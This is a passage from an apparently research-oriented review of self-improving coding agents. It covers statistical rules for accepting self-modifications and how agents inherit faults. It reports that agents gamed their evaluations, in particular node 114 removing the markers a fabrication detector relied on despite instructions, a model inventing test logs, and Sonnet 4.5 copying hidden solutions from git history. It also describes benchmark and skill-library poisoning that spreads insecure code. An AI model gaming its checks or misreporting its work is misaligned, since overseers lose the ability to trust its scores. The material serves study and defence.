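Some recent systems avoid selection bias by keeping benchmark scores out of the search. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) presents ELITE, which looks for limitations in an agent's source code, tries several changes to the same parent, and combines the compatible ones. Automatic checks confirm only that the result works. The final agent solved 73.3% of SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% of Polyglot.

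In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent modifies itself using records of its earlier self-modifications and is tested on benchmarks separately. Each search ends with two agents, and the paper reports their average score instead of the better score. This average was higher than the starting agent's score in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The paper also reports gains of up to 11.2 points for individual agents, but choosing the largest gain brings back selection bias.

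A search without scores can't directly detect when a sensible-looking change makes the agent worse. The alternative is to keep the scores but require stronger evidence before accepting a change.

### An error budget for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; since heavily revised) replaces Schmidhuber's proof of usefulness with a statistical certificate. The certificate supports the narrower claim that the candidate scores higher on average than the current version on a stated test, and it allows a small chance of error.

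The system may use any data to create and screen candidates. It then freezes the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule, and compares the two versions on newly drawn tasks. The result $X_i$ is 1 if only the candidate solves task $i$, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 otherwise. One form of certificate treats these results as a series of bets:

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i).$$

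The system starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a share $\lambda$ of its current capital on each task. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the capital isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The system can therefore check after every task and accept the candidate as soon as the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. Repeating an ordinary significance test until it passes would raise the error rate.

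As with the safety gates described earlier, a constant error rate per test makes a mistake more and more likely as the number of candidates grows. Wu and colleagues therefore spread a total error budget $\delta$ over the whole run, for example by giving the $k$th test

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

With $\delta = 5\%$, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays within 5%, however many candidates the system tests. A failed test also uses up its share. Later candidates need more evidence because their shares are smaller. In the betting example, ten straight wins are enough in the first test, but the tenth test requires nineteen.

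### How many improvements the budget rejects

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a program that chooses settings for numerical integration. They ran 2,000 searches of 40 rounds each. When the system accepted any candidate that was ahead after eight tasks, it accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of the searches. With the certificates, it accepted none, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took almost nine times as many evaluations.

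However, fresh confirmation at a constant 5% per test also produced no errors, so the error budget wasn't what prevented them. This method used fewer resources and ended with a slightly higher score. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even the simple rule made no errors, so the extra testing had no benefit.

In simulations with noisier evidence, the shared budget made the system reject more real improvements. In one of them, a strong improvement won 55% of comparisons with the current version, and a weak one won 52.5%. With the budget, the system rejected 98% of the improvements it was offered, many of them in a quick screening before the formal test. Without the budget, it rejected 93%. When strong improvements won 62.5% of comparisons, it rejected 72% with the budget and 70% without it. Nearly all the changes that the budget stopped the system from wrongly accepting had no effect, so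 the budget did little to reduce actual harm.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how often an improvement that wins 55% of comparisons would pass the formal test, with at most 512 comparisons:

| Test in the run | Chance that the simulated test accepts it | Highest possible chance for any test with the same error limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 4.6% | 14.6% |
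| 40th | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would clearly help, but by the fortieth attempt even a perfect one would reject 96% of such improvements. The remedy is more data per test, which is expensive for coding agents. Wu and colleagues also prove that, with a budget like this and a fixed limit on comparisons per test, the simulated system will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually. They say their bound is far too loose to predict when.

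In their one full demonstration on a real learning system, they trained an image classifier and used 25,000 comparisons per test. The first change passed and raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second scored 0.4 points higher during development but did slightly worse in the fresh comparisons, so the system rejected it. Two decisions are too few to establish a long-run error rate. The certificate also covers only the fixed pool of about 50,000 images that the system drew its comparisons from.

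The revised paper no longer counts some of the earlier results as certified. The changes had positive average effects in an image-classification experiment and a simulated lunar landing, but the published statistical bounds did not support the claim that the changes had passed.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

Preventing even one mistaken update is a demanding goal for an agent with only a few hundred test tasks. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, present a method called TRUST that instead limits the expected proportion of bad updates among those the system accepts:

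$$E\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right] \le q.$$

$R$ is the number of accepted updates, and $F$ is the number of these that lower the agent's true score by at least $\varepsilon$. In the main experiments, $q$ is 30% and $\varepsilon$ is 10 points. The formal guarantee is weak, because ten accepted updates that each lower the true score by 9 points would count as no errors. Wu and colleagues warn that small losses can accumulate under this kind of rule.

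TRUST also becomes less strict as it accepts more updates. With the budget split equally across 30 rounds, a test has an error limit of 1% before any update is accepted and 5% after four are, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine's limits keep shrinking. A language model can shift more of the budget to promising candidates. If it picks the wrong ones, the system may miss improvements, but the guarantee still holds.

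The guarantee depends heavily on an assumption about reused data. TRUST draws its test tasks from the same pool in every round, so later candidates may adapt to tasks that the system has already seen. Gao and colleagues allow for this with a correction $\beta$ of 0.01. With this setting, the guarantee requires that a candidate that truly loses 10 points or more still appears to lose at least 8 on average on the reused tasks. An agent that studies its own failures might well break this assumption, and the paper gives no way to estimate the right correction from data.

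The experiments used three benchmarks, covering question answering, reading comprehension and programming, and two language models. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

| Rule for accepting updates | Final gain | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: any higher score on the validation tasks | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 50.6% |
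| PACE: a separate statistical test each round | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, first version of the test | 0 points | None accepted | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, second version | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The greedy rule provides the most direct evidence here on whether agents adapt to a benchmark more than they improve. Nearly half of the updates that raised its validation score brought no improvement on 300 separate test examples. (The exact share is uncertain, since 300 examples can't reliably distinguish a small gain from a small loss.)

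Yet the greedy rule's final gain was only 1.2 points below TRUST's, and was higher in two of the six combinations. The greedy rule accepted many bad updates, but also far more of the good ones than TRUST did. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability. Its largest fall in score during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 for the greedy rule.

The Statistical Gödel Machine did badly because 200 validation examples gave it too little evidence. Its own demonstration used 25,000 comparisons. Its rule suits systems that are easy to test and where one bad update would do serious damage.

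### When a system can become almost anything

A test that reuses data can still be reliable if the system has only a limited range of versions to choose from. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, formalize this for systems that learn to classify examples. They ask when a single sample size is enough, whatever distribution the data come from, for the system to probably do almost as well as the best version it could reach.

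Their answer uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of a family's flexibility, which is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. The guarantee exists if and only if the VC dimension of all reachable versions taken together stays below a fixed limit. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because a system could move through endless simple versions and eventually match any set of labels.

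For example, suppose a system classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its fit. A polynomial of degree 59 can match any labels on 60 examples, even labels assigned by coin toss. Once the system can use that degree, a perfect score on those examples is no evidence that it will classify new ones correctly.

In Wang and colleagues' model, a self-modifying agent changes itself only after proving that the change immediately raises its utility. If utility measures performance on the available data, the agent can prove that every change meets this requirement and still lose the ability to generalise.

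They propose a "Two-Gate" rule. A new version must belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with VC dimension at most $K$. It must also reduce the error on $n$ validation examples by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where

$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta_V)}{n}}$$

and $\delta_V$ is the accepted chance of failure. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. The system can reuse the same validation examples, because the margin already allows for the luckiest member of the whole family.

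For a coding agent, this margin would be very large. If the scaffold could differ from the original by at most 1,000 characters, or about 8,000 bits, there would be about $2^{8000}$ possible versions, and a family of that size has a VC dimension of at most 8,000. With $K$ set to this limit and constants ignored, a margin term of 0.1 would require about 800,000 validation tasks.

This is a worst-case calculation, and Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often generalise far better than such bounds predict. A system with no limit on its reachable versions may still improve, but its validation scores can't guarantee that it will. The results also assume a single, unchanging data distribution, which is doubtful for an agent whose users give it new kinds of work as it improves.

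### What a certified score leaves out

A certificate of improvement covers only the score the designers chose. Wu and colleagues state that their method can't repair a badly chosen objective and doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. Similarly, drawing fresh tasks from SWE-bench Verified wouldn't fix the benchmark's faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks miss properties such as safety and robustness, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

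The certificates also don't measure whether a version might lead to better ones. Two steps towards the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent lowered the score, and a rule requiring improvement at every step would have rejected both. The original Gödel machine's target theorem takes later rewrites into account, which is one reason it is much harder to prove.

Rare harm is especially easy to miss. Suppose a new version solves 5% more tasks than its parent but deletes a user's files once in every thousand runs. A test of 200 tasks has an 82% chance of including no deletions. If a deletion does happen, the evaluator may still count the task as a success, because the benchmark's tests check only whether the code works.

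## Cases in which a system gamed its own evaluation

Even an accurate score can miss rare harm, but an agent that edits its own code can also make its score false by changing the records from which the evaluator calculates it. The score can then rise although the agent is no better. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which they define as optimising a measurable objective instead of solving the problem it stands for. Their clearest case comes from a separate search in which they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop a language model from inventing test results.

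### Test results without a test

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the main experiment, normally uses a tool by sending a structured request. The scaffold then runs the tool and returns the result. But when the model's input grew very long and included all the earlier requests and results, it sometimes wrote both the request and the result itself, as ordinary text.

In the published example, the task concerned the part of Django that opens a PostgreSQL command line. No tests ran, but the model wrote what looked like a request to run the project's tests, followed by a log in which six tests passed in 0.001 seconds. It then described what each test had supposedly checked, added that the speed was normal because the tests only simulated the database program, and concluded that the problem was fixed.

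According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's summary of its project with a university laboratory, the invented log also becomes part of the model's context, so the model later treats it as evidence that its code has passed.

### A search for agents that don't invent results

Zhang and colleagues ran the new search for 150 rounds with the same settings as the main experiment, except for the scoring rule and the number of tasks. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that invents tool results on one task is likely to do so on others.

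When an agent used a tool, its scaffold logged the tool's name, input and result with special markers. A model that imitates these logs tends to copy the markers too, so the detector treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of an invented tool call.

An agent could earn up to two points on each of three tasks. It earned the first point if its log contained no invented tool calls, and could then earn the second by using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the tasks, so an agent with two points on two tasks and one on the third would score 1.67.

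This score doesn't measure whether the agent solved the tasks, so an agent could get a perfect 2.0 with three wrong solutions, as long as it kept using tools and made nothing up.

Node 96, an agent in the archive, had the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, which made invented calls easier to detect. Later agents in the lineage tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the output when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial solution without objective hacking.

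That seems fair, although deleting the invented text also removes any markers that the detector would have found in it. If the deleted text also stays out of the model's context, the model can no longer treat it as a real test result, which prevents much of the harm even if the model keeps inventing tool calls. The exact score is less reliable because it is the best of 150 agents on three tasks, and selection bias probably inflated it.

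### How node 114 got a perfect score

Node 114 reached a score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The second replaced the marked entries in the log with an ordinary record of the tool's name, input and result. The agent's instructions prohibited changing the markers.

The model could still invent tool calls after this edit, but its log no longer contained any markers to copy. The detector found none, so it reported the log as clean. Zhang and colleagues confirm that node 114 had not solved the underlying problem. They don't explain how the node also earned the points for using tools in every call.

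The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents during self-modification. They report that objective hacking was more frequent when the code was visible, but they give no rates, so it's unclear how much hiding it helped. Hiding it evidently wasn't enough, since the agent could still see and edit the code that wrote the markers.

### Invented logs, objective hacking and overfitting

Reports of this experiment tend to conflate different faults. Sakana AI presents the invented test log as an example of the system hacking its reward function, but the paper treats the log as a hallucination and applies the term "objective hacking" to node 114.

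The paper's distinction is more accurate. SWE-bench runs its own tests to score a solution, so a log the model made up doesn't raise the score. It may lower it, because the agent stops looking for errors that a real test would have revealed. The log is also text from a single task, and the model can produce it without any change to the agent's code.

Node 114 meets both conditions for objective hacking, because its measured score rose without the agent achieving what the score was meant to measure. An edit to the agent's code caused this, so the false score would persist from one task to the next.

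Overfitting is a different problem, because an overfitted agent, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's may have been, does solve the tasks that guided its search. Testing it on new tasks can reveal the overfitting. Such tests would probably not have exposed node 114, because the detector would have found no markers on the new tasks either. A test on freshly drawn tasks, like the Statistical Gödel Machine's, could therefore have certified the edit as an improvement.

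Each fault needs its own check. An auditor can detect an invented log by comparing the model's text with a record of the tools that actually ran. For node 114, the auditor has to measure invented tool calls without relying on the markers, for example by reading the transcripts. To detect overfitting, the auditor has to test the system on new tasks.

Zelikman and colleagues observed that some of the code STOP generated disabled a safeguard. Disabling a safeguard is objective hacking only if it also raises the score.

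### What the evidence shows about intent

Sakana AI describes node 114 as "sabotaging" the detector and says more work is needed to stop the model from attempting to cheat. Some evidence supports this language. The agent removed the markers despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. Hacking was also more frequent when agents could read the detector's code, which suggests that information about the detector influenced some of the edits.

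But node 114's edit could also have been careless. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which is an ordinary way to improve a log. The agent couldn't see the code that depended on the markers. Language models also sometimes ignore instructions without gaining anything.

The more edits a search tries, the more likely it is to find a hack by accident, even if no individual edit is intended to game the score. This search tried 150 modifications and scored each one, and an edit that disables the detector by accident gets the same score as one that does so deliberately.

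Zhang and colleagues print the diff for node 114, but not the feature request that led to it or the model's reasoning. The diff shows that the edit broke an instruction and made the score false, but not why the model made it. A more informative experiment would repeat the same modification many times, with and without an explanation of what the markers are for, and count how often the model removes them. If the explanation made removal more common, that would be better evidence that the model was aiming at the score.

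The evidence of intent is weaker still for the invented test log. The fault appeared when the input was very long, and it did not directly raise the benchmark score. A model that continues text plausibly could produce the explanation for the 0.001 seconds without any aim to deceive, even though the explanation looks like an attempt to make a lie convincing.

### A rule that credited itself with discoveries

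Objective hacking is much older than language models. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a case in an early self-modifying program of the same name, which used rules called heuristics to search for new concepts. Each heuristic had a "Worth" of up to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been. Other things being equal, the program preferred heuristics with a higher Worth. It also recorded which person or heuristic had created each new entry.

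One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat couldn't at first understand what made it so good. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This is objective hacking in the same sense as node 114. Worth was supposed to measure a heuristic's contribution, and H59 raised its own Worth by changing the record of which heuristics had contributed. EURISKO generated many variations on its heuristics and rewarded those with successful results. H59 happened to exploit how the program assigned credit, so there's no reason to attribute an intention to it.

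Lenat found this kind of fault particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics could have changed any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small part of the program that they could not change.

Another faulty heuristic in EURISKO was a rule to delete all heuristics written by the machine because they were terrible. The machine had written this one too, and it was among the first that EURISKO deleted. The rule could have done far more damage than H59, but it wasn't objective hacking because it didn't involve a false measure of success.

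### When a loophole is the right answer

EURISKO's best-known success also came from exploiting rules. It designed fleets for Traveller, a game of space combat, and won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat estimated his own share of the first win at 60%, since he had removed bad heuristics about every 12 hours.

Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, enough to run the ship at full strength.

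This trick would be useless in a real navy, and Lenat says that EURISKO mostly found loopholes in the game's rules rather than insights into naval design. He didn't regard this as a fault, because the goal was to win the tournament. If he had used the game to find good designs for real ships, the same crew of 101 would have been a case of objective hacking.

Whether a high score is a hack therefore depends on what the designers wanted, and they don't always state this beforehand. In node 114's case, Zhang and colleagues had stated that they wanted agents that didn't invent tool results, and they had specifically ruled out changing the markers.

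### Answers in a task's version history

An agent can also get a false score without changing its own code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested several self-modifying agents on programming tasks in the style of Polyglot. Each task's folder was a git repository, which stores successive versions of files. The folder showed the agent only the instructions and an unfinished function, but the system had left a later version, containing the hidden tests and a reference solution, in the repository's history.

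In some preliminary runs of Hyperagents, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the git history and recovered both the tests and the solution. Roesner and Kohno noticed this in the records of how the agent had solved its tasks. A diff of the agent's code wouldn't have shown it, because the agent had used ordinary git commands and left its own code unchanged.

If the score is meant to measure programming skill, copying the answer counts as objective hacking. It also resembles overfitting in that the agent would do worse on tasks without the leak. New tasks would expose the copying only if the system prepared them differently, because tasks with the same mistake in their history would produce the same false scores.

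Roesner and Kohno also found the leak in the original Darwin Gödel Machine's code, which calls its Polyglot results into question. They suggest that the older models in the published Hyperagents experiments may not have exploited the leak, and the same may be true of the original system. Its best agent solved less than a third of the full benchmark, and would probably have solved far more if it had routinely copied reference solutions. Widespread copying is therefore unlikely, but there may have been a few cases.

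Sonnet 4.5 was the only model Roesner and Kohno tried that revealed the leak. An unchanged evaluator that seems sound with one model may therefore fail with a more capable one. Hyperagents' developers confirmed the problem and the proposed fix, which is to remove the history from the agent's copy of the repository. Anyone who runs the older code with a newer model would need to do the same.

### How the researchers caught node 114

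Sakana AI says the researchers could detect node 114's hack because the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a traceable lineage of every change. The lineage let them compare node 114 with its parent and see that its perfect score came from lines that removed the markers.

They also had advantages that an auditor would often lack. They had designed the markers and forbidden changes to them. They already knew that the model invented tool calls, so they knew what to look for in its output. A perfect score after just two modifications was also a reason to look closely. H59 similarly attracted attention because its Worth was almost the highest possible.

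Suppose instead that an edit raises an agent's coding score from 40% to 43% by exploiting a weak test that nobody knows about. The lineage would still contain the edit, but the score would look like normal progress, and a reviewer would have no reason to single out that edit. The case of node 114 shows that a lineage can help explain a suspicious result. The researchers can't estimate from it how many hacks a review would miss, because they know only about the ones they found.

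Zhang and colleagues also report that they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated. This is useful evidence about a supervised experiment in a sandbox, but its strength depends on how likely their review was to recognise such behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the same process could make agents safer and more transparent if the evaluation rewarded those properties. Node 96 gives this some support, since it reduced a known fault through changes to its own code. But the experiment was small, and they describe it as preliminary. They don't report testing node 96 on other tasks, so it's unclear how well the improvement would carry over.

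A safety score can be hacked like any other score. This search was meant to make agents more honest about their tool use, but it ranked an agent that had disabled the detector above one that had partly fixed the problem.

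## Faults and malicious changes that later versions inherit

Contamination is a fault or malicious behaviour that enters one version of a system and passes to later ones. For example, any agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine built from node 114 would have inherited that node's altered log. Compilers had this problem long before language models did, because programmers use each version of a compiler to build the next. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows how a compiler can pass on a backdoor even when its source code is clean.

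### A backdoor that is missing from the source code

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, worked with a C compiler that was itself written in C. He first changed the compiler to recognise the Unix `login` program and compile it into a version that accepted a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own.

Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the first change, so Thompson added a second, which made the compiler detect when it was compiling its own source and insert both changes. He compiled the modified source once, installed the result, and restored the original source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the installed compiler produced another compiler with the same backdoor.

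A harmless example from the same lecture shows how a compiler can pass on information that its source lacks. C programmers write `\n` for a new line, and the compiler converts it to a number. To add `\v` for a vertical tab, Thompson put the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiled it. He could then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the newly compiled version converted `\v` to 11. The number no longer appeared in the source, but every later compiler inherited it.

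Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. Someone who approves a program by reading its source still relies on the compiler, and the compiler relies on the hardware. The root of trust is the first part of this chain, which people accept without checking it against anything earlier, and every later check relies on it.

### Compiling twice to check a compiler

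The classic reply is diverse double-compiling, an idea that Henry Spencer proposed in 1998. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, works it out in detail. Suppose we have a suspect compiler $A$, the source code $s_A$ that supposedly produced it, and a second compiler $T$ from elsewhere. If $c(s, X)$ is the result of compiling source $s$ with compiler $X$, the test is whether

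$$c\big(s_A,\; c(s_A, T)\big) = A.$$

The inner step compiles the source with $T$. The resulting compiler usually differs from $A$ in its machine code, because $T$ generates code differently, but it should behave as the source specifies, as should $A$ if it hasn't been tampered with. The outer step compiles the same source again with the new compiler, and this time the output should match $A$ bit for bit. If $A$ contains a backdoor that isn't in the source, the two won't match.

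Wheeler recommends first compiling $s_A$ with $A$ itself, to confirm that $A$ can reproduce itself. A compiler that passes may still be malicious, since Thompson's was designed to reproduce itself. Detecting malice depends on the second compiler, which may be slow or even contain its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect this test. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack.

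*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports a formal proof of the method and tests on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. It also notes that a compiler can pass and still be malicious, because passing shows only that the source accurately represents the machine code. Someone still has to read the source.

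### What would correspond to this for an agent

The language model's weights are the part of an agent that resembles Thompson's machine code. A bad instruction in the scaffold is visible, but people may not recognise it as bad or know where it came from.

A rough equivalent of Wheeler's test would repeat the self-improvement from the same first agent, using a different model or benchmark, and compare the results. The comparison would be difficult because Wheeler's method requires a compiler that gives the same output each time, and two runs of a self-modifying agent normally produce different scaffolds even when nobody has tampered with them. Wheeler sees a similar problem in checking computer chips, for which it is hard to construct a meaningful test of equality.

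An auditor could compare the two agents' behaviour instead of their text, but would need some idea of what the fault might be to choose tasks that bring it out. The comparison would also miss any bad behaviour that both models share.

### Poisoned benchmarks

Roesner and Kohno studied a version of Thompson's attack in which the attacker controls only the benchmark that guides an agent's self-improvement. The first agent and its language model are clean. They asked whether later versions would write insecure code on ordinary tasks after the benchmark was gone.

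The main poisoned benchmark favoured code that doesn't check a website's certificate, which is evidence of the site's identity. Without this check, someone on the network can impersonate the site. But the page still loads, so a normal test of the code will pass.

Roesner and Kohno let three kinds of agent evolve on this benchmark, with clean versions of the benchmark as controls. They then gave each evolved agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each, and counted the solutions that skipped the check:

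| Agent | Language model | After poisoned runs | After clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0/30 and 0/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30 and 30/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/30 and 0/30 | No run |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30 and 30/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |
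| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 | No run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 and 30/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |

The first three rows don't show a successful attack on the original Darwin Gödel Machine. In preliminary experiments with its usual prompt, which asks for general improvements, it produced no tools that would spread the fault. Roesner and Kohno had to alter the prompt, which a real attacker in their scenario couldn't do. Zhang and colleagues had written the original prompt to prevent overspecialisation, so its value as a defence seems accidental.

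The other two systems needed no such change. Their agents added instructions about certificates to their own prompts, and the language model applied those instructions too broadly. In one run, the instruction referred to a type of certificate common on test servers, but the agent also skipped certificate checks for ordinary public websites.

The 30 solutions in each cell come from a single evolved agent. They show that an agent with the fault applies it very consistently, but they are weak evidence of how often a poisoned benchmark would succeed. The evidence for that comes from five poisoned runs with unaltered systems, all of which succeeded. This is probably close to a best case for the attacker, because Roesner and Kohno chose this fault after trying five kinds, and they leave open whether a few poisoned tasks in a large benchmark would have any effect.

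The fault also carried over to larger tasks in which fetching a web page was a minor step, such as finding a city's coordinates. When these tasks gave only a web address and didn't mention a secure connection, the contaminated agents skipped the check in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, while the original agents never skipped it.

A second fault, skipping the signature check on signed data, spread less reliably. It appeared in 43 of 48 solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 from Hyperagents and 15 from the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

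Sonnet 4.5 avoided the certificate fault in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine but not in the other two systems, so the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Newer models may resist such faults better, but Roesner and Kohno don't expect stronger models alone to solve the problem. A model that knows the secure method can still adopt an insecure one if that raises its score.

### Reviewers that approved the fault

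Before the Self-Improving Coding Agent makes a change, three language-model reviewers examine the proposal. This safeguard might have caught the problem, but in both runs with Qwen, all three reviewers supported skipping the certificate check everywhere. They raised objections about complexity and testing, but none about security.

In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the part of the agent that proposes changes flagged the behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The committee's feedback was only to simplify the guidance, and the insecure instruction remained in the final agent.

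Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto insecure changes. In the first generation, it approved the fault on the grounds that it applied only to test environments, and half of the later solutions were insecure. In the next generation, it required the agent to try the secure method first, and all the solutions were secure.

This is one experiment with one model, but it suggests that a dedicated reviewer can help. It also shows that such a reviewer can accept the benchmark's requirements as a justification for a change. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that ordinary code enforces regardless of the score. That would stop the agent from overriding a rejection, but the reviewer could still fail to reject a change that it should.

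Warnings in the task itself were also unreliable. Contaminated agents always kept the signature check on tasks with names such as `authenticate_user`, but a contaminated Hyperagents agent skipped the certificate check in a function named `secure_fetch`.

### Removing an inherited fault

Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and let it evolve further on other benchmarks. They counted insecure solutions again on the same ordinary tasks:

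| Benchmark used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen | Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen | Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned one, as a control | 29/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| The clean version | 28/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| A general security benchmark with an added certificate task | 27/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| One designed to penalise this particular fault | 8/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

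All three contaminated agents earned perfect scores on the clean benchmark, so they had no reason to remove the fault, and it remained. Thompson's compiler actively reinserted its backdoor, but here an instruction stays in the prompt until a version without it scores higher on some evaluation.

The security benchmark's failure is more surprising. Its certificate task was worded so generally that it often didn't trigger the faulty behaviour, and the agents passed it about half the time. That left little pressure to change the instruction, which kept affecting tasks that mentioned a secure web address.

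Only the benchmark designed with knowledge of the poison had a substantial effect, and it removed the fault completely only in Hyperagents. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine gained a second, secure tool but kept the insecure one and sometimes used it. The Self-Improving Coding Agent narrowed its instruction to special cases and then wrote secure code on all 30 tasks, but the remaining instruction could still affect other tasks. A defender who knows this much about a fault could probably find the offending text and delete it by hand.

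Chen and colleagues explain that recovery is harder to establish than an attack because one successful path proves that an attack works, whereas a repair has to cover every place where the fault could become active again. They reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence about repairing an agent's descendants or retesting the agent once it resumes changing itself.

### Malicious skills that an agent copies

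An agent can also copy a fault from an example in a shared skill library without running the original. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read stored skills before writing new ones. They placed eight malicious skills among 232 harmless ones and tested six language models on 153 software tasks. For each task, the agent saw the five skills whose descriptions matched best, then wrote and stored a skill of its own.

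After researchers planted malicious skills in the agents' libraries, the agents copied harmful code into a new skill on 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks, depending on the model. These rates were 18 to 32 percentage points higher than in a control without the harmful code. By the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted. Most of the copies ran, but only in a sandbox with fake credentials.

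The planted skills included text that encouraged copying. Without that text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the harmful code on 11.1% of tasks, so some of the copying was ordinary imitation.

The experiment probably overstates the risk for an agent that seldom writes skills, because the researchers asked for a new skill on every task. They also selected tasks that suit tool-writing. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 41.8% on those tasks and 25.8% on the whole benchmark of 500 tasks.

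Wu and colleagues then tested whether deleting the planted skills would end the contamination. They ran five more rounds, each replacing half of the library with newly written skills. The contamination persisted in three of the six models. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, agents copied harmful code on 68% of tasks in the last round, even though the only harmful examples left were their own earlier copies. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, the contamination disappeared almost immediately.

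Wu and colleagues explain the difference with a model from epidemiology. The average number of new malicious skills that each existing one produces per round is

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi,$$

where $q$ is how often later tasks retrieve the skill, $c$ is the chance that the agent then copies it, and $\phi$ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. Suppose later tasks retrieve a skill four times per round, the agent copies it half the time, and half of the copies stay. Then $\rho$ is 1 and the contamination just maintains itself. Below 1 it tends to die out.

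DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied most readily, but its skills were so specific to one task that later tasks didn't retrieve them. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote more general skills, which kept reappearing. General skills normally make a library more useful, so the best libraries may also spread faults most easily. The formula is only a rough guide. With the measured values, it wrongly predicted that the contamination would persist in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, probably because copies competed for retrieval.

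### Defences for a skill library

Existing detectors did badly on the skills that agents had written themselves. A blocklist of the planted names caught none of the copies, because the agents chose new names. A code scanner caught 85% but also flagged 19% of clean skills, and it caught only 7% after a small change to the harmful code. Two language-model classifiers caught 2% and 11%.

Wu and colleagues had much more success with four lines in the system prompt that tell the agent to distrust text in a retrieved skill that demands copying, and to refuse to reproduce it. In the main test, this reduced the copying rate to at most 1.8%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. The highest rate in any of their tests was 6.7%, on a group of only 15 tasks. But they designed both the attack and the defence, and when they left out the instruction to refuse, the copying rate rose towards its original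 level.

A second defence restricts what the agent may read. New skills go into quarantine, and the agent can't retrieve them until a curator has approved and signed them. Wu and colleagues prove that copies of a malicious skill then have only a negligible chance of spreading further, if the agent can't forge a signature and the curator controls what enters the library. The agent may still copy and run the original once. Waiting for review slows self-improvement. The defence also depends on the curator, because a mistaken approval would let a fault through.

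### Harmful changes without an attacker

A self-modifying agent can also pass on faults that nobody planted. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" and look for it in agents that change their tools, memory, workflow or weights.

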